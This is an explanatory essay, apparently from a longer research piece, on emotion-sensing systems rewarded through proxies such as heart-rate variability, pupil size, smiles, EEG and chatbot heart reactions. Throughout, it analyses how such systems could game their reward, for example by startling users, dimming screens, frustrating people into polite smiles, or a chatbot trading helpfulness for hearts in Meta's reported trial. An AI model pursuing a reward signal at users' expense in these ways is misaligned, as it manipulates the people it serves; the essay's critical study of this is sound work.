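The heart speeds up a little when a person breathes in and slows down when they breathe out. Slower breaths give it more time to do both, so heart rate usually varies more overall, whatever the person is thinking about. A system can exploit this if it controls something that people breathe along with, such as a slow musical phrase or a circle that expands and shrinks on a screen.

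The reading also depends on which measure of variability the system uses. Breathing at 15 breaths a minute produces a fluctuation every four seconds, within the band of roughly two and a half to seven seconds that researchers associate with breathing. At six breaths a minute, the fluctuation comes every ten seconds, outside that band. A system that tracked only the band could therefore report a fall in variability even as total variability rose. If it treated high variability as a sign of calm, it would learn to discourage slow breathing, while a system that tracked the total would learn to encourage it.

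A fright can raise heart-rate variability too. In Argasiński's experiment, two common measures of it rose at the explosion, with an effect size of about 0.78, and did not change reliably at any other event. Heart rate dropped at the explosion, as it often does when something abrupt catches a person's attention. That slowing probably increased the variation by lengthening some of the gaps between beats. The sensor timed beats only to the nearest hundredth of a second, which is coarse for this purpose. But if the result holds up, a system designed to calm people by raising their heart-rate variability could be rewarded for startling them with explosions.

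### Brightness and pupil size

Pupils widen when people are aroused and when the light dims. In *Background luminance effects on pupil size associated with emotion and saccade preparation*, Cherng, Baird and colleagues (2020) measured both effects in 23 people as they listened to emotional sounds in front of a dark or a brighter screen.

Listeners' pupils averaged 3.95 millimetres across with the dark screen and 3.19 with the brighter one, a difference of 0.76 millimetres. Pupil size differed by only 0.055 millimetres with the dark screen and 0.072 with the brighter one between sounds that a listener found more arousing and less arousing. Changing the screen's brightness therefore changed pupil size more than ten times as much as changing how arousing the sound was.

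Researchers usually subtract the size of the pupil just before the stimulus, but this does not remove the effect of screen brightness. By that measure, the less arousing sounds widened the pupil by 0.40 millimetres with the dark screen, while the more arousing ones widened it by 0.33 millimetres with the brighter screen. A recogniser that did not account for brightness would rank the less arousing sounds as more arousing.

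A system needs only control of its own screen to use this route. Commercial products already change brightness at emotional moments. In *Do pupillary responses during authentic slot machine use reflect arousal*, Kim, Murch and colleagues (2022) had 53 gamblers play a real slot machine for up to 20 minutes. Their pupils widened by about 3% when the machine awarded a round of free spins. The screen's brightness hardly changed at that moment, so excitement is the more likely explanation. Ordinary wins did not widen the pupils more than losses did, but the screen's brightness also changed during wins, which could have hidden a response to winning. In a second experiment with 12 people, scrambled pictures with a similar difference in brightness were enough to change pupil size.

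Lighting the room well can reduce the effect of screen brightness on pupil size. *eSEE-d*, a dataset of eye recordings, used a well-lit room and seated 48 people 80 centimetres from the screen. The correlation between the film's brightness and pupil size was below 0.2 for half of them and above 0.4 for only four. But *Arousal-based pupil modulation is dictated by luminance* reports that bright light also weakens the effect of arousal on the pupil, so lighting the room removes some of the signal too. It also doesn't work for virtual-reality headsets, which shut out the room's light.

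### Muscles and brain recordings

A loud sound can make muscles contract before the listener has worked out what it was. *A broadband acoustic stimulus is more likely than a pure tone* compares how often tones and bursts of noise triggered a startle response in a neck muscle. Louder sounds triggered it more often. Noise triggered it more often than a pure tone of equal intensity at 100, 108 and 116 decibels, but not at 82 or 124. A sound generator could therefore cause more startles by making its output more like noise, without raising the volume.

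Muscle activity can swamp the brain's much weaker signals in EEG. If a recogniser has learned to associate an EEG pattern with excitement, a tense jaw or neck may add enough high-frequency activity to imitate that pattern. To change the signal this way, the system would need to control something that makes people tense up, blink or clench their teeth. A gentler way is to change the tempo of music, since Daly and colleagues found EEG rhythms that matched tempo changes. Software that removes muscle activity helps with the first problem but not the second, because the rhythms that match the tempo come from the brain.

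### Smiling while frustrated

Smiles seem a better guide to pleasure than sweat or pupil size, and some systems, such as Chu and colleagues' checkers-playing robot, count smiles towards a reward. *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) tested what people's faces do when a computer frustrates them.

Researchers asked 27 graduate students to evaluate a web form that had been rigged to fail. It rejected the date they entered, then required at least 500 characters about themselves, and finally showed distorted text that was nearly illegible. A large timer ran throughout, and the form displayed a false claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes. The students then had to explain to a camera why they had been so slow. Later, they watched a popular video of a baby laughing uncontrollably.

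Close to 90% of the students smiled when they were frustrated, although they reported strong frustration afterwards. In a separate experiment, 15 people described a frustrating memory and tried to show the emotion on their faces, and close to 90% of them did not smile. A recogniser trained on acted frustration would therefore learn to associate frustration with not smiling, which is almost the opposite of what people do. Five standard classifiers that used both face and voice averaged 82% accuracy at telling acted frustration, delight and neutral states apart, but only 42% when the states were real.

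The researchers suggest that the students were smiling to be polite or to cope. Even people alone in a room may smile out of politeness if they imagine an audience. The researchers cite an experiment by Fridlund in which people who believed their friends were watching the same pleasant video in another room smiled as much as people whose friends were beside them.

A system that maximised smiles could therefore learn to frustrate people, provided it could control how often it failed and whether the user felt watched. An apologetic character that makes mistakes and then asks for feedback on camera might get many smiles. Designers who checked only the smiles would wrongly conclude that users loved it.

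The timing of a smile contains more information. Hoque and colleagues took clips of 20 smiles from the form task and 14 from the video. People judging these clips recognised only about half of the frustrated smiles. A classifier that tracked how each smile changed from second to second was right about 92% of the time. Some delighted smiles built gradually, whereas some frustrated students started with a big social smile that soon disappeared.

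That result comes from only 34 clips, and the training data could include the same student's other smile. Delighted smiles also lasted 13.8 seconds on average, against 7.5 for frustrated ones, so the classifier may have relied heavily on length. It could still be useful for spotting frustration in ordinary use. As a reward, though, it would favour anything that produces long smiles, and nobody has shown that only delight produces them.

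### Posed smiles that make people happier

All these routes depend on a system being able to change the signal without changing the feeling. There is good evidence that smiles and feelings are not completely separable. According to the facial feedback hypothesis, a person's expression influences their emotion, so smiling makes people somewhat happier.

The largest test is by the Many Smiles Collaboration, which included supporters and critics of the idea. *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022) reports data collected online from 3,878 people in 19 countries. Participants believed the study was about how movement affects mental arithmetic. They held a happy and a neutral expression for five seconds each and then rated their happiness from 1 to 7. Some copied a photograph of a smiling actor, others followed instructions to move particular muscles,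 and the rest held a pen between their teeth to force a smile or between their lips to prevent one.

The main analysis included only the 1,504 people who passed the quality checks and showed no sign of having guessed the purpose. Happiness was 0.49 points higher after the happy expression for those who copied the photograph, and 0.40 points higher for those who moved the muscles. With the pen, the difference was 0.04 points and not significant. *Kinds of Replication* describes an earlier test of the pen method with 1,894 people, which also found almost no effect. With looser criteria for including participants, the 2022 study did find a pen effect of 0.14 points.

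The effect was larger in people who guessed the hypothesis, but it still appeared in those who didn't. It was also larger in people who felt their smile resembled a genuine one. The effect may occur because people notice themselves smiling and infer that they are happy, or because the smile triggers other parts of the bodily response. Biting the pen may work poorly because it doesn't feel like smiling or because it uses the wrong muscles.

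Half a point is a modest gain, though looking at mildly positive photographs had a similar effect (0.30 points). Smiling did not significantly reduce anger or anxiety. A system that got frustrated people to smile might therefore make them slightly happier but no less annoyed. Many of the collaboration's members doubted that exercises such as smiling in the mirror would do much for well-being.

Expressions can also make people feel worse. *SMILE, YOU'LL FEEL BETTER* (Kravljaca and Stanley, 2024) reports an experiment in which younger and older adults felt less happy and more angry when they posed an angry face. The participants knew which expression they were posing, so some may have given the answers they thought were expected.

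At least one device, Tsujita and Rekimoto's HappinessCounter, has put the idea into practice by counting a person's smiles and giving feedback in a mirror. According to *Promoting Positive Affect through Smartphone Photography*, its users became happier and smiled more naturally after ten days. It is hard to know how much of this came from smiling and how much from users expecting the device to make them happier, as its name suggests.

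### False heartbeats

People's beliefs about their bodies can affect their emotional judgements even if the beliefs are false. In an experiment by Valins (1966), 60 male students looked at pictures of semi-nude women while hearing a recording that some of them thought was their own heartbeat. *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the men gave the highest ratings to the pictures that came with a quickening heartbeat.

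Several later experiments also found higher ratings with a quickening heartbeat than with a steady one. But Beck, Elliott and colleagues (1988), in *False physiological feedback and emotion*, suggest that participants may just be giving the ratings they think are expected. In the last of their four experiments, only people who said they were supposed to rate the pictures with feedback higher did so, whether the feedback was about heartbeats or eyeblinks. In one replication that Sun and colleagues review, the effect also appeared in men who knew that the sounds were not heartbeats, as long as they were told to pay attention to the sounds.

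Rating a picture as attractive is also different from feeling aroused by it, just as rating a song as relaxing is different from feeling relaxed. Studies of anxiety come closer to measuring felt emotion. Azevedo and colleagues gave people a heartbeat-like vibration 20% slower than their resting heart rate while they prepared a speech. People who received the vibration felt less anxious and had lower skin conductance than people who didn't, so both the signal and the feeling improved. In a study by Costa and colleagues, people were less anxious with a vibration at 60 beats a minute than with no vibration or one that matched their true heartbeat.

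Other results are less encouraging. In *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior*, people looked at pictures of snakes and heard false heartbeats suggesting that they were not afraid, but this did not significantly reduce their fear. *Probing the Interoceptive Network by Listening to Heartbeats* reports that fast heartbeat sounds raised felt arousal but had no significant effect on valence or anxiety. In the review by Sun and colleagues, only four of the 25 studies of bodily feedback were rated "good" for quality.

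The effect also depends on what else could explain the heartbeat. *Modulation of Emotional Appraisal by False Physiological Feedback during fMRI* describes an experiment in which 12 people judged faces while resting or squeezing a handgrip. *Psychophysiology of neural, cognitive and affective integration* explains that neutral faces seemed more intense to them when they heard a fast heartbeat at rest, but not during exercise. When exercising, they already had a reason for their heart to race.

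A false signal may also strengthen whatever emotion is already there. In *Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment*, pulses on the wrist imitated a heartbeat while people rated emotional faces. The pulses had no effect on average, but with more exposure, fast pulses made positive faces seem more positive and negative faces more negative. Slow pulses had the opposite effect. A game that played a racing heartbeat to increase excitement might therefore make a frightened player more frightened.

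A person's heart rate does not always follow false feedback about it. In *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, people's hearts beat more slowly when they heard a faster false heartbeat than when they heard a slower one (an effect size of 0.36), perhaps because the body was compensating. Rohrmann and colleagues told 60 men facing a public speech that their bodies were either calm or aroused. Those told they were calm tended to feel less anxious, though the difference was not quite significant, but their heart rate changed more than the other men's. If that change was an increase, a system that monitored heart rate would have classified the reassuring message as a failure.

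### When a direct effect reaches the feeling

Slow breathing may be the most useful case for designers. Relaxation exercises have long relied on it, and many people find it calming. If a piece of music makes a listener breathe slowly, her heart-rate variability may rise directly because of her breathing, but the breathing may then calm her. Correcting the reading for breathing would remove an error and also some of the benefit. To find out how much of each it would remove, a trial would have to compare slow breathing with an equally restful and convincing exercise at a normal pace. It would also have to ask people how they feel, because someone can breathe slowly enough to raise her variability and still worry.

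The earlier calculation, in which a system picks the best of 100 stimuli, can take account of this. Let the reading be F + D as before, where F is the effect on the feeling and D is the direct effect on the signal. Now suppose that each unit of D also changes the feeling by c units:

total change in feeling = F + cD

When direct effects vary three times as much as F and the two are independent, the feeling improves by 0.79 if c is zero and by 1.51 if c is 0.1. If the stimuli that move the signal most are also unpleasant, so that c is −0.2, the feeling worsens by 0.63. The reading rises by 7.93 in all three cases.

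Even a weak influence of the signal on the feeling can therefore decide whether a system helps. Slow breathing and a comfortable smile probably have a positive c, while a sudden bang may well have a negative one. Dimming the screen to widen the pupils probably has a c close to zero. The influence must also have a limit, since a person can smile only so broadly, and half a point of happiness may be most of what a posed smile can add. False heartbeats don't fit this equation, because they can change what people feel without first changing their actual heartbeat. A system that shows users its reading can do the same, and an inaccurate reading of "calm" might help calm some of the people who see it.

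## When people learn to produce the signal themselves

In biofeedback training, people see or hear a measurement of their own body and try to change it. For example, a sensor on the forehead might control the pitch of a tone, so that the tone falls as the muscle relaxes. Neurofeedback is biofeedback that uses measurements of the brain. Clinicians have tried biofeedback for problems including anxiety, headaches and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

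Biofeedback is a closed loop, like an adaptive music player, but the person does the learning. As *Music in the loop* (Sayal, Direito and colleagues, 2025) describes it, equipment records the signal, a computer turns it into a picture or sound, and the person uses this to decide whether to keep their current mental strategy or try another. With practice, people settle on whatever changes the signal, although some never manage to change it.

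People have many more ways to change a reading than a music player does. They can recall a holiday, breathe more slowly, sit still or clench their teeth. They also know how they feel, so they could reject a strategy that changes the signal but leaves them tense. But they have little reason to do so if the display responds only to the signal. Biofeedback experiments can therefore test directly whether people who learn to change a signal also reach the intended state.

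### Relaxing the forehead

In the 1970s, many clinicians used feedback from the frontalis, a muscle in the forehead, as a general treatment for tension. They assumed that a person who learned to relax it would also relax the rest of the body. Wilkinson, in *A Critical View of the Current Use of Electromyographic Biofeedback*, traces this assumption to early trainees' reports. Budzynski and Stoyva wrote in 1969 that most of their trainees had felt the relaxation spread from the forehead to other muscles. In 1974 they reported measurements that seemed to confirm this, since muscle activity fell in the forearms as well as the foreheads of seven young men.

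Alexander (1975) tested 28 adults and found no evidence that relaxation spread from the forehead to the forearm or lower leg. Freedman, Glaros and Papsdorf then trained 12 students and found that relaxation spread to the masseter, a nearby jaw muscle, but not to the forearm. A later review, *Generalization of Frontalis Electromyographic Feedback to Adjacent Muscle Groups* (1981), concluded that biofeedback teaches people to control a specific muscle and does not relax even the muscles next to it.

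One reason, according to Wilkinson, is that tense people carry their tension in different places, so relaxing the forehead does little for someone whose shoulders are tense. Forehead training did seem to work for tension headaches, which directly involve the muscles of the head. The clinicians Whatmore and Kohli went further and measured eight parts of the body before deciding which muscles to train, though they did not quantify their results.

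The 1969 trainees may still have been right about how they felt. Someone who sits quietly and expects to relax may well feel relaxed all over, even if their forearm is no looser than before. In that case, the session made them feel more relaxed, but not by lowering their forehead activity. A system that used forehead activity to measure general tension could go wrong in the opposite way, because a person can relax their forehead while clenching their fists.

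### The alpha experience

Alpha waves, a rhythm in EEG recordings, are usually strongest at the back of the head when a person is awake with their eyes closed. Early neurofeedback enthusiasts believed that people who learned to produce more alpha would enter a calm and pleasant state, which became known as the "alpha experience". In the 1970s, William Plotkin and other psychologists asked whether the rhythm caused this experience. The experience might have come from the trainees' expectations, and the extra alpha from what they did with their eyes.

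Alpha tends to weaken when a person looks at something and strengthen when they stop, so a trainee who wants more alpha can learn to let their gaze go out of focus. This would change the signal directly, much as tensing a muscle changes an EEG reading. A quiet room and a promise of bliss might be enough to produce the pleasant feeling.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the feedback and the promise independently. Some trainees would receive true feedback and others false, and half of each group would hear in advance about the alpha experience. If the experience depended on the promise and not on how much alpha people produced, expectation would be the better explanation. Recording eye movements would help show how the trainees raised their alpha.

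Newer forms of alpha training have a similar difficulty. Sayal and colleagues describe a system by Dekker and colleagues in which elite gymnasts listened to their favourite music, which sounded thin and distant when their alpha was low, and rich and full when it was high. Takabatake and colleagues added white noise to classical music and turned the noise down as alpha rose. In both systems, people who produce more alpha hear better-sounding music, which could improve their mood even if alpha itself has no effect on it. To rule this out, a control group would need to hear music that sounded equally good but did not depend on their alpha.

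Fedotchev did not tell listeners that their alpha controlled the loudness of the music. They just listened with their eyes closed. This makes it less likely that they were trying to manipulate the signal, but people can learn a habit without knowing it, so they could still have learned to change their alpha directly.

### What sham feedback rules out

Sham feedback looks or sounds like the real thing but does not depend on the person's own signal in the same way. The display might show random values or a recording from someone else. Researchers use it because people often improve for reasons that have nothing to do with the signal. They get better at a task with practice, they expect the training to work, or they recover on their own. In a simple model, the average improvements in the two groups are

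true feedback = effect of the signal-based feedback + practice + expectation + recovery

sham feedback = practice + expectation + recovery

The difference between the groups then estimates the effect of feedback based on the right signal.

*Evaluating Closed-Loop EEG Feedback for Simulated Prosthetic Vision in Immersive VR* (2026) shows why the comparison with sham feedback matters. People practised a task in virtual reality with simulated artificial vision. After each attempt, a coloured screen gave them feedback on how engaged they had been. One group's feedback came from their own EEG, while the other group received random, or sham, feedback. The average error fell by 7.18 degrees with true feedback, from 17.84 to 10.66, and by 6.86 degrees with sham feedback. The improvement therefore probably came from practice, but without the sham group it would have looked like an effect of the feedback.

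Subtracting the effect of sham feedback from that of true feedback works only if practice and expectation have the same effect in both groups. If people with sham feedback notice that the display doesn't respond to them, they may give up, which would make true feedback look better than it is. Kiffer, Fridlund and Fowler (1981) compared three common kinds of control in *Effects of alternative control procedures for electromyographic biofeedback relaxation training*. The choice of control depends on what a study is trying to rule out, and Sayal and colleagues report that researchers still do not agree on which is best.

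A sham group also cannot show whether the signal changed because the feeling changed. Suppose people with true feedback learn to raise an "excitement" reading by tensing their jaws. People with random feedback could not discover this trick, so the true-feedback group would do better. The experiment would correctly show that the feedback had an effect, even though people had only learned to tense their jaws.

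Researchers can deal with this by asking both groups how they feel. *Neurofeedback Tunes Scale-Free Dynamics in Spontaneous Brain Activity* (2015) describes such a design, in which 40 healthy people received half an hour of true or sham EEG feedback and rated how calm they were before and after it. For ethical reasons, the patients with PTSD in the same research all received true feedback, so any improvement would be harder to attribute to the training.

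### Rewarding a hidden brain pattern

Decoded neurofeedback makes it much easier to control for people's expectations, because they do not know what the system is rewarding. It uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. A recogniser detects a particular pattern across many points in the brain, and people earn money for producing it. They find out how well they did but not what the pattern represents.

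*Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* describes an early use of the method by Koizumi and colleagues. They first made participants afraid of certain images by pairing them with electric shocks. Then they told participants to "somehow" regulate their brain activity, and rewarded the pattern that went with one of the images. Afterwards, the participants' bodies reacted less to that image.

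*Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears* (Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to existing fears, such as those of snakes or spiders. Exposure therapy, the standard treatment, requires patients to face what they fear, and many drop out. The researchers hoped to get a similar benefit by rewarding people whenever their brain activity matched the pattern for the feared animal, without making them think about the animal.

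To learn the patterns, the researchers showed 30 people 3,600 pictures of animals and objects in 40 categories. Each person's brain represents a snake slightly differently, so they used responses to the other 39 categories to work out how one person's brain activity corresponds to another's, a method called hyperalignment. They could then train a recogniser for one person's snake pattern on up to 29 other people's responses to snakes. It was correct 82% of the time, compared with 72% for a recogniser trained on the person's own responses.

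Seventeen people who were highly afraid of at least two animals took part in the training. For each person, a computer chose one of the two animals as the target and the other as a control. In each attempt, the person had six seconds to "activate a pattern in their brain", and then saw a disc whose size showed how closely the pattern matched the target. A bigger disc meant more money. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which animal was the target. When participants had to choose between the two animals after five days, they picked the right one only 47% of the time.

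The untreated animal serves as a sham condition. Expectation, practice in the scanner and familiarity with the pictures should affect responses to both animals about equally, so a larger change for the targeted animal suggests that the training itself had an effect.

Before and after the training, participants looked at pictures of both animals. Their skin conductance responses to the target fell (effect size 0.55), while their responses to the control animal did not. Responses in the amygdala, a brain structure that helps detect and learn about threats, also fell for the target (effect size 0.62) but not for the control animal. The researchers point out that these effects are similar in size to published effects of exposure therapy, but a weaker bodily response is not necessarily as valuable to a patient as less fear.

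Reported fear did not change, according to a later paper by some of the same researchers. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues had already considered that the method might affect only the body. They accept that skin conductance and amygdala activity may be better described as responses to threat than as the experience of fear, and write that their results are "exactly in accordance with this prediction". They also suggest that people might feel the benefit if they knew more about what the training was for.

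#### The trial with phobia patients

*A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* (Cushing, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on people with diagnosed phobias of at least two animals. This time participants knew that the training was a treatment for phobia, but not which animal it targeted. They never saw pictures of their feared animals while the researchers were building the recogniser. The researchers planned to include 30 people, but because of the pandemic the main analysis covers 18 who trained for one, three or five days.

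Participants tried strategies such as thinking about their families, imagining rollercoaster rides, doing mental arithmetic and picturing the circle on the screen getting bigger. None reported thinking about either phobia, yet the target pattern was more active during training than the control pattern.

The table gives the average results before and after training. The amygdala response is relative to the response to an animal the person did not fear. The reaction time comes from a test in which people quickly judged whether an animal would fit in their hand.

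| Measure | Target animal | Untreated animal |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala response | 0.50 → −0.10 | 0.31 → −0.13 |
| Reported fear | 3.63 → 3.87 | 4.20 → 4.28 |
| Reaction time (seconds) | 1.00 → 0.93 | 1.01 → 0.96 |

The amygdala response to the target animal fell significantly, by 0.60, which was more than the fall of about 0.43 for the untreated animal. Because both responses fell, much of the fall may have come from something that affected both, such as getting used to the pictures. The difference in reaction times was borderline statistically significant.

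The earlier result could not be confirmed with skin conductance. Only nine people had complete recordings, and their skin conductance did not respond clearly to the phobic pictures even before training, so there was no clear response for training to reduce.

Reported fear rose slightly for both animals, though not significantly. Cushing and colleagues had predicted before the trial, based on the earlier study, that it would not change. They suggest that pictures viewed in a scanner may not have caused enough fear for an improvement to show, or that the training may affect automatic responses to threat more than the experience of fear. The ratings were far enough above the bottom of the scale to leave room for improvement, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. But picture ratings from 17 people could easily fail to show a small benefit, or one that appears only when a patient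 meets a real spider.

In both trials, the loop rewarded a pattern in the brain's visual areas rather than a lower amygdala response or less sweating, so people were not learning to manipulate a fear reading. But the trials give reason to doubt that a lower fear reading means less fear. A system that judged the treatment by amygdala activity alone would have counted the 2024 trial as a success, although the patients were just as afraid of the pictures as before.

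A brain recogniser that predicts fear ratings might not solve this. Cushing and colleagues explain that some visual areas seem to predict how afraid people say they are, but researchers find the same association when they use brain data from people who report no fear. The recogniser has probably learned which animals are commonly feared, so it can predict fear when someone sees a spider, whether or not that person is afraid.

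The researchers see the method as a possible first step before exposure therapy. If a patient's body reacts less, the exposure might be easier to bear, and the patient might later feel less afraid. Testing this requires trials that measure more than bodily responses. UCLA's *Unconscious Reduction of Fear Through Decoded Neuro-reinforcement* describes a follow-up trial that measures reported fear and whether people approach or avoid the animal, and that will examine how changes in the amygdala relate to those outcomes. PlainTrial's *Unconscious Reduction of Fear Through Decoded Neuro-Reinforcement*, a copy of the registry entry, lists a target of 60 participants and an expected completion date of 30 September 2026.

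*PTSD therapy with fMRI-decoded neurofeedback bypassing conscious exposure* (Chiba, Ide and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial with 58 women who developed PTSD after violence by men. Each woman will receive both the real training and a control version, six months apart. The main outcome is a clinician's rating of her symptoms, and the researchers will count a ten-point improvement as clinically meaningful. They will also test whether symptoms improve more in women whose skin conductance and amygdala responses fall more. Such a link would be much better evidence that the bodily change matters to patients.

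### Feedback about arousal

The evidence for biofeedback is more favourable when the goal is to perform well. Faller, Cummings and colleagues, in *Regulation of arousal via online neurofeedback improves human performance*, start from the Yerkes–Dodson law, which holds that people perform best at moderate arousal. Their participants wore virtual-reality headsets and steered an aircraft through a series of rings, which became smaller every 30 seconds. A flight ended after 90 seconds or when the participant missed a ring.

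During some flights, a computer estimated arousal from the person's EEG and used the estimate to set the loudness of a heartbeat sound. In others, the loudness followed a sham signal, which was an equal mix of the real estimate and an artificial one. The remaining flights had no sound. On the hard course, people flew about seven seconds longer with true feedback than in silence. Their heart-rate variability also rose and their pupils narrowed, which suggests they were less aroused.

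In *Multimodal Physiological Decoding Reveals Individualized Arousal Dynamics in Closed-Loop Neurofeedback*, Anirudh Natarajan and Paul Sajda later reanalysed the data from 16 participants, using a new recogniser that estimates arousal from heart activity, breathing, skin conductance and pupil size. Neither true nor sham feedback significantly changed the overall course of arousal. This is surprising because heart-rate variability and pupil size had both changed in the original analysis. The new recogniser combines them with other signals, so a change in one or two may not have been enough to shift its overall estimate.

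Natarajan and Sajda also doubt that the original EEG estimate measured arousal well. The researchers had trained it to distinguish large rings from smaller ones, so it may have detected how hard the task was. Performance peaked at an estimate of about 62 out of 100 on the easy course and 76 on the hard one. Natarajan and Sajda argue that the best level should not shift so much with difficulty if the estimate measured arousal. With the new recogniser, the best level was about 51 on both courses.

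That is a point in the new recogniser's favour, but it was also trained to distinguish ring sizes, so it could partly be detecting effort or movement. Its estimates correlated strongly with heart rate, but this is weak support because heart rate was one of its inputs.

The researchers acknowledge that 16 people are too few to test their idea that feedback helps at critical moments, such as just before a small ring. The heartbeat may also have worked as a warning. If the EEG estimate followed the difficulty of the task, a louder heartbeat would have given people a cue to concentrate, without necessarily calming them.

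The experiment therefore supports a benefit for performance and gives mixed evidence about bodily arousal. The reanalysis used no self-reports, so it doesn't show what people felt. A pilot who flies for longer may feel calmer, or may feel more stressed but control the aircraft better.

Relaxing the forehead often left the forearm unchanged, but pupil training provides clearer evidence that a trained change in one signal can be part of a wider change in the body. In *Through the eye to the brain*, people learned mental strategies for widening and narrowing their pupils. Their hearts beat faster when they widened their pupils than when they narrowed them, and by the end of training this difference was larger in people who had received biofeedback than in a control group. Brain scans also showed changes in brainstem areas that regulate arousal.

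The pupil is probably a better training signal because it is connected to the system that controls arousal throughout the body. A designer could choose signals by checking whether people who learn to change one also change others that the system does not reward. But a faster heart and a more active brainstem are still bodily responses, so no one could tell whether the feeling had changed too without asking people how alert or calm they felt.

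### Performing for a recogniser

People also learn to change a signal when someone else sets the reward. The smile-activated office doors in Beijing gave workers the same kind of feedback as a biofeedback machine. People who train with biofeedback usually want to feel calmer, but the workers may only have wanted to get to their desks.

An employer could create a similar incentive by scoring workers' faces or voices for cheerfulness. Workers could respond by acting cheerful or by hiding anger and boredom behind a neutral expression, especially if the score affected their pay and they could guess what raised it. A posed smile may cheer them up a little, but it wouldn't make a bad job pleasant.

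Faked expressions make an existing recogniser less accurate. Suppose call-centre workers are happy during half of their calls. Before anyone monitors them, they smile on 90% of the happy calls and 20% of the unhappy ones. Out of 100 calls, they smile on 45 happy ones and 10 unhappy ones, so a smile indicates happiness 82% of the time. Once the employer starts to reward smiling, they smile on 80% of the unhappy calls as well. They now smile on 45 happy calls and 40 unhappy ones, so a smile indicates happiness only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% of all calls that are happy.

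The employer could retrain the recogniser on the new recordings, but the result will depend on the labels. If the labels come from workers' honest reports of their feelings, perhaps given confidentially to independent researchers, the recogniser will learn to give smiles less weight. It may then rely more on another signal, such as tone of voice. If rewards then depend on tone of voice, workers will have a reason to change that too.

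Labels from the employer's own survey could be worse. A worker who fakes a smile to please the employer has the same reason to tick "happy" on the form. Suppose workers tick "happy" for all 40 calls in which they smiled but were unhappy. All 85 calls with smiles are then labelled "happy", so a recogniser that equates smiling with happiness matches the survey on every one, but it is wrong about the worker's feelings in 40 of them, or 47%. Testing it on more recordings from the same company would not reveal the problem, because the test labels would contain the same false answers.

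Masking can also harm people who are not hiding anything. If many angry workers keep a straight face and later admit they were angry, a recogniser trained on their recordings may learn to associate a straight face with anger. It could then flag a calm colleague as angry because she seldom smiles, and she would have to act cheerful to correct the mistake.

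## Chatbots trained on users' emotional reactions

A chatbot usually has access to the words its users type, a record of what they click, and perhaps the sound of their voices, but not their sweat or heartbeats. Developers can still build a feedback loop from these signals. The chatbot replies, the user reacts, and training makes the kinds of reply that drew good reactions more common.

The problem of direct effects also applies to chatbots, although the findings about breathing and pupils don't. Users may answer a cheerful farewell with a heart emoji because people like to return a friendly gesture, even if the conversation didn't improve their mood. Tapping a heart is also deliberate, so it is more like the smiles that opened office doors in Beijing than like a rise in skin conductance.

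The music player at Philips learned from one worker and then chose songs for that same worker. A chatbot company, by contrast, normally trains a single model on the pooled reactions of many users, so what pleases some users affects the replies everyone gets.

### Happiness as a stated aim

In 2024 Hume AI, a voice-technology company, launched a voice system that responds to a speaker's tone as well as their words. According to the company's announcement, the system learns from users' reactions by "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". The company also presented such systems as a way to align AI with human well-being.

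Users' happiness, satisfaction and well-being don't always change together. Suppose a woman has shouted at her sister and asks a chatbot whether she was in the wrong. If it says she did nothing wrong, she may be pleased and tap a heart, but her mood that evening may be no better because the quarrel is still going on. Suggesting that she apologise might serve her interests best, though it could earn no heart and make her feel worse for an hour.

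Pleasing a user, improving her mood and serving her interests often go together, as when a chatbot correctly answers a question that was worrying her. But they need different measures. A heart reaction can show that a reply pleased her. Measuring the change in her mood requires asking how she feels before and after the conversation. Her interests are the hardest to measure, since that takes a longer follow-up and some judgement about what is good for her.

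Hume's announcement states an aim without explaining how the system would measure happiness. A Hume AI product page repeats the aim, but the figures it gives are for emotion recognition. For example, it reports that adding vocal and facial expression to language cut the error in estimating video bloggers' moods by a factor of 2.4. That could make readings of existing videos more accurate, but it doesn't show that people who talk to the voice system become happier.

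The company has since changed direction. HIT Consultant's *Hume AI Taps Appen Veteran Andrew Ettinger as CEO* (2026) reports that co-founder Alan Cowen moved to Google after the two companies signed a licensing agreement, and that Hume now wants to supply research infrastructure to AI laboratories. Hume also offers to evaluate other companies' voice models, and its *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* presents a benchmark for this that covers how well the models understand, express themselves and respond. A model could score well on this benchmark without making its users any happier.

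### A chatbot rewarded for hearts

Meta has published a much more detailed account of training on reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's messages. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart.

They chose hearts partly because people who use them tend to come back. If the share of a new user's first-day messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This may only mean that people who like the chatbot both use more hearts and keep coming back. People can also keep using something that doesn't make them happier.

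The researchers trained a reward model on a million conversations, 100,000 of which ended with a message that had received a heart. The model estimates the chance that a reply in a given conversation will receive a heart. They checked it against ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not directly optimised for hearts. Across these versions, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried them.

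They then made the score part of the chatbot's reward. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, each scored by its own reward model. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, giving three versions of the chatbot. During training, the chatbot repeatedly generated four replies to a prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

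| | No weight on hearts | Lower weight | Higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 18.7%) and by 28% with the higher one, and the larger rise is much more certain. The true uncertainty is probably greater than the interval suggests, because the calculation treats every message as independent, while a few users may leave many hearts each.

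The reward model's average score rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than hearts did, but the differences are within the margin of error. The reward model therefore remained a reasonable predictor of hearts even after the chatbot had trained against it. The relationship between hearts and what people felt is weaker.
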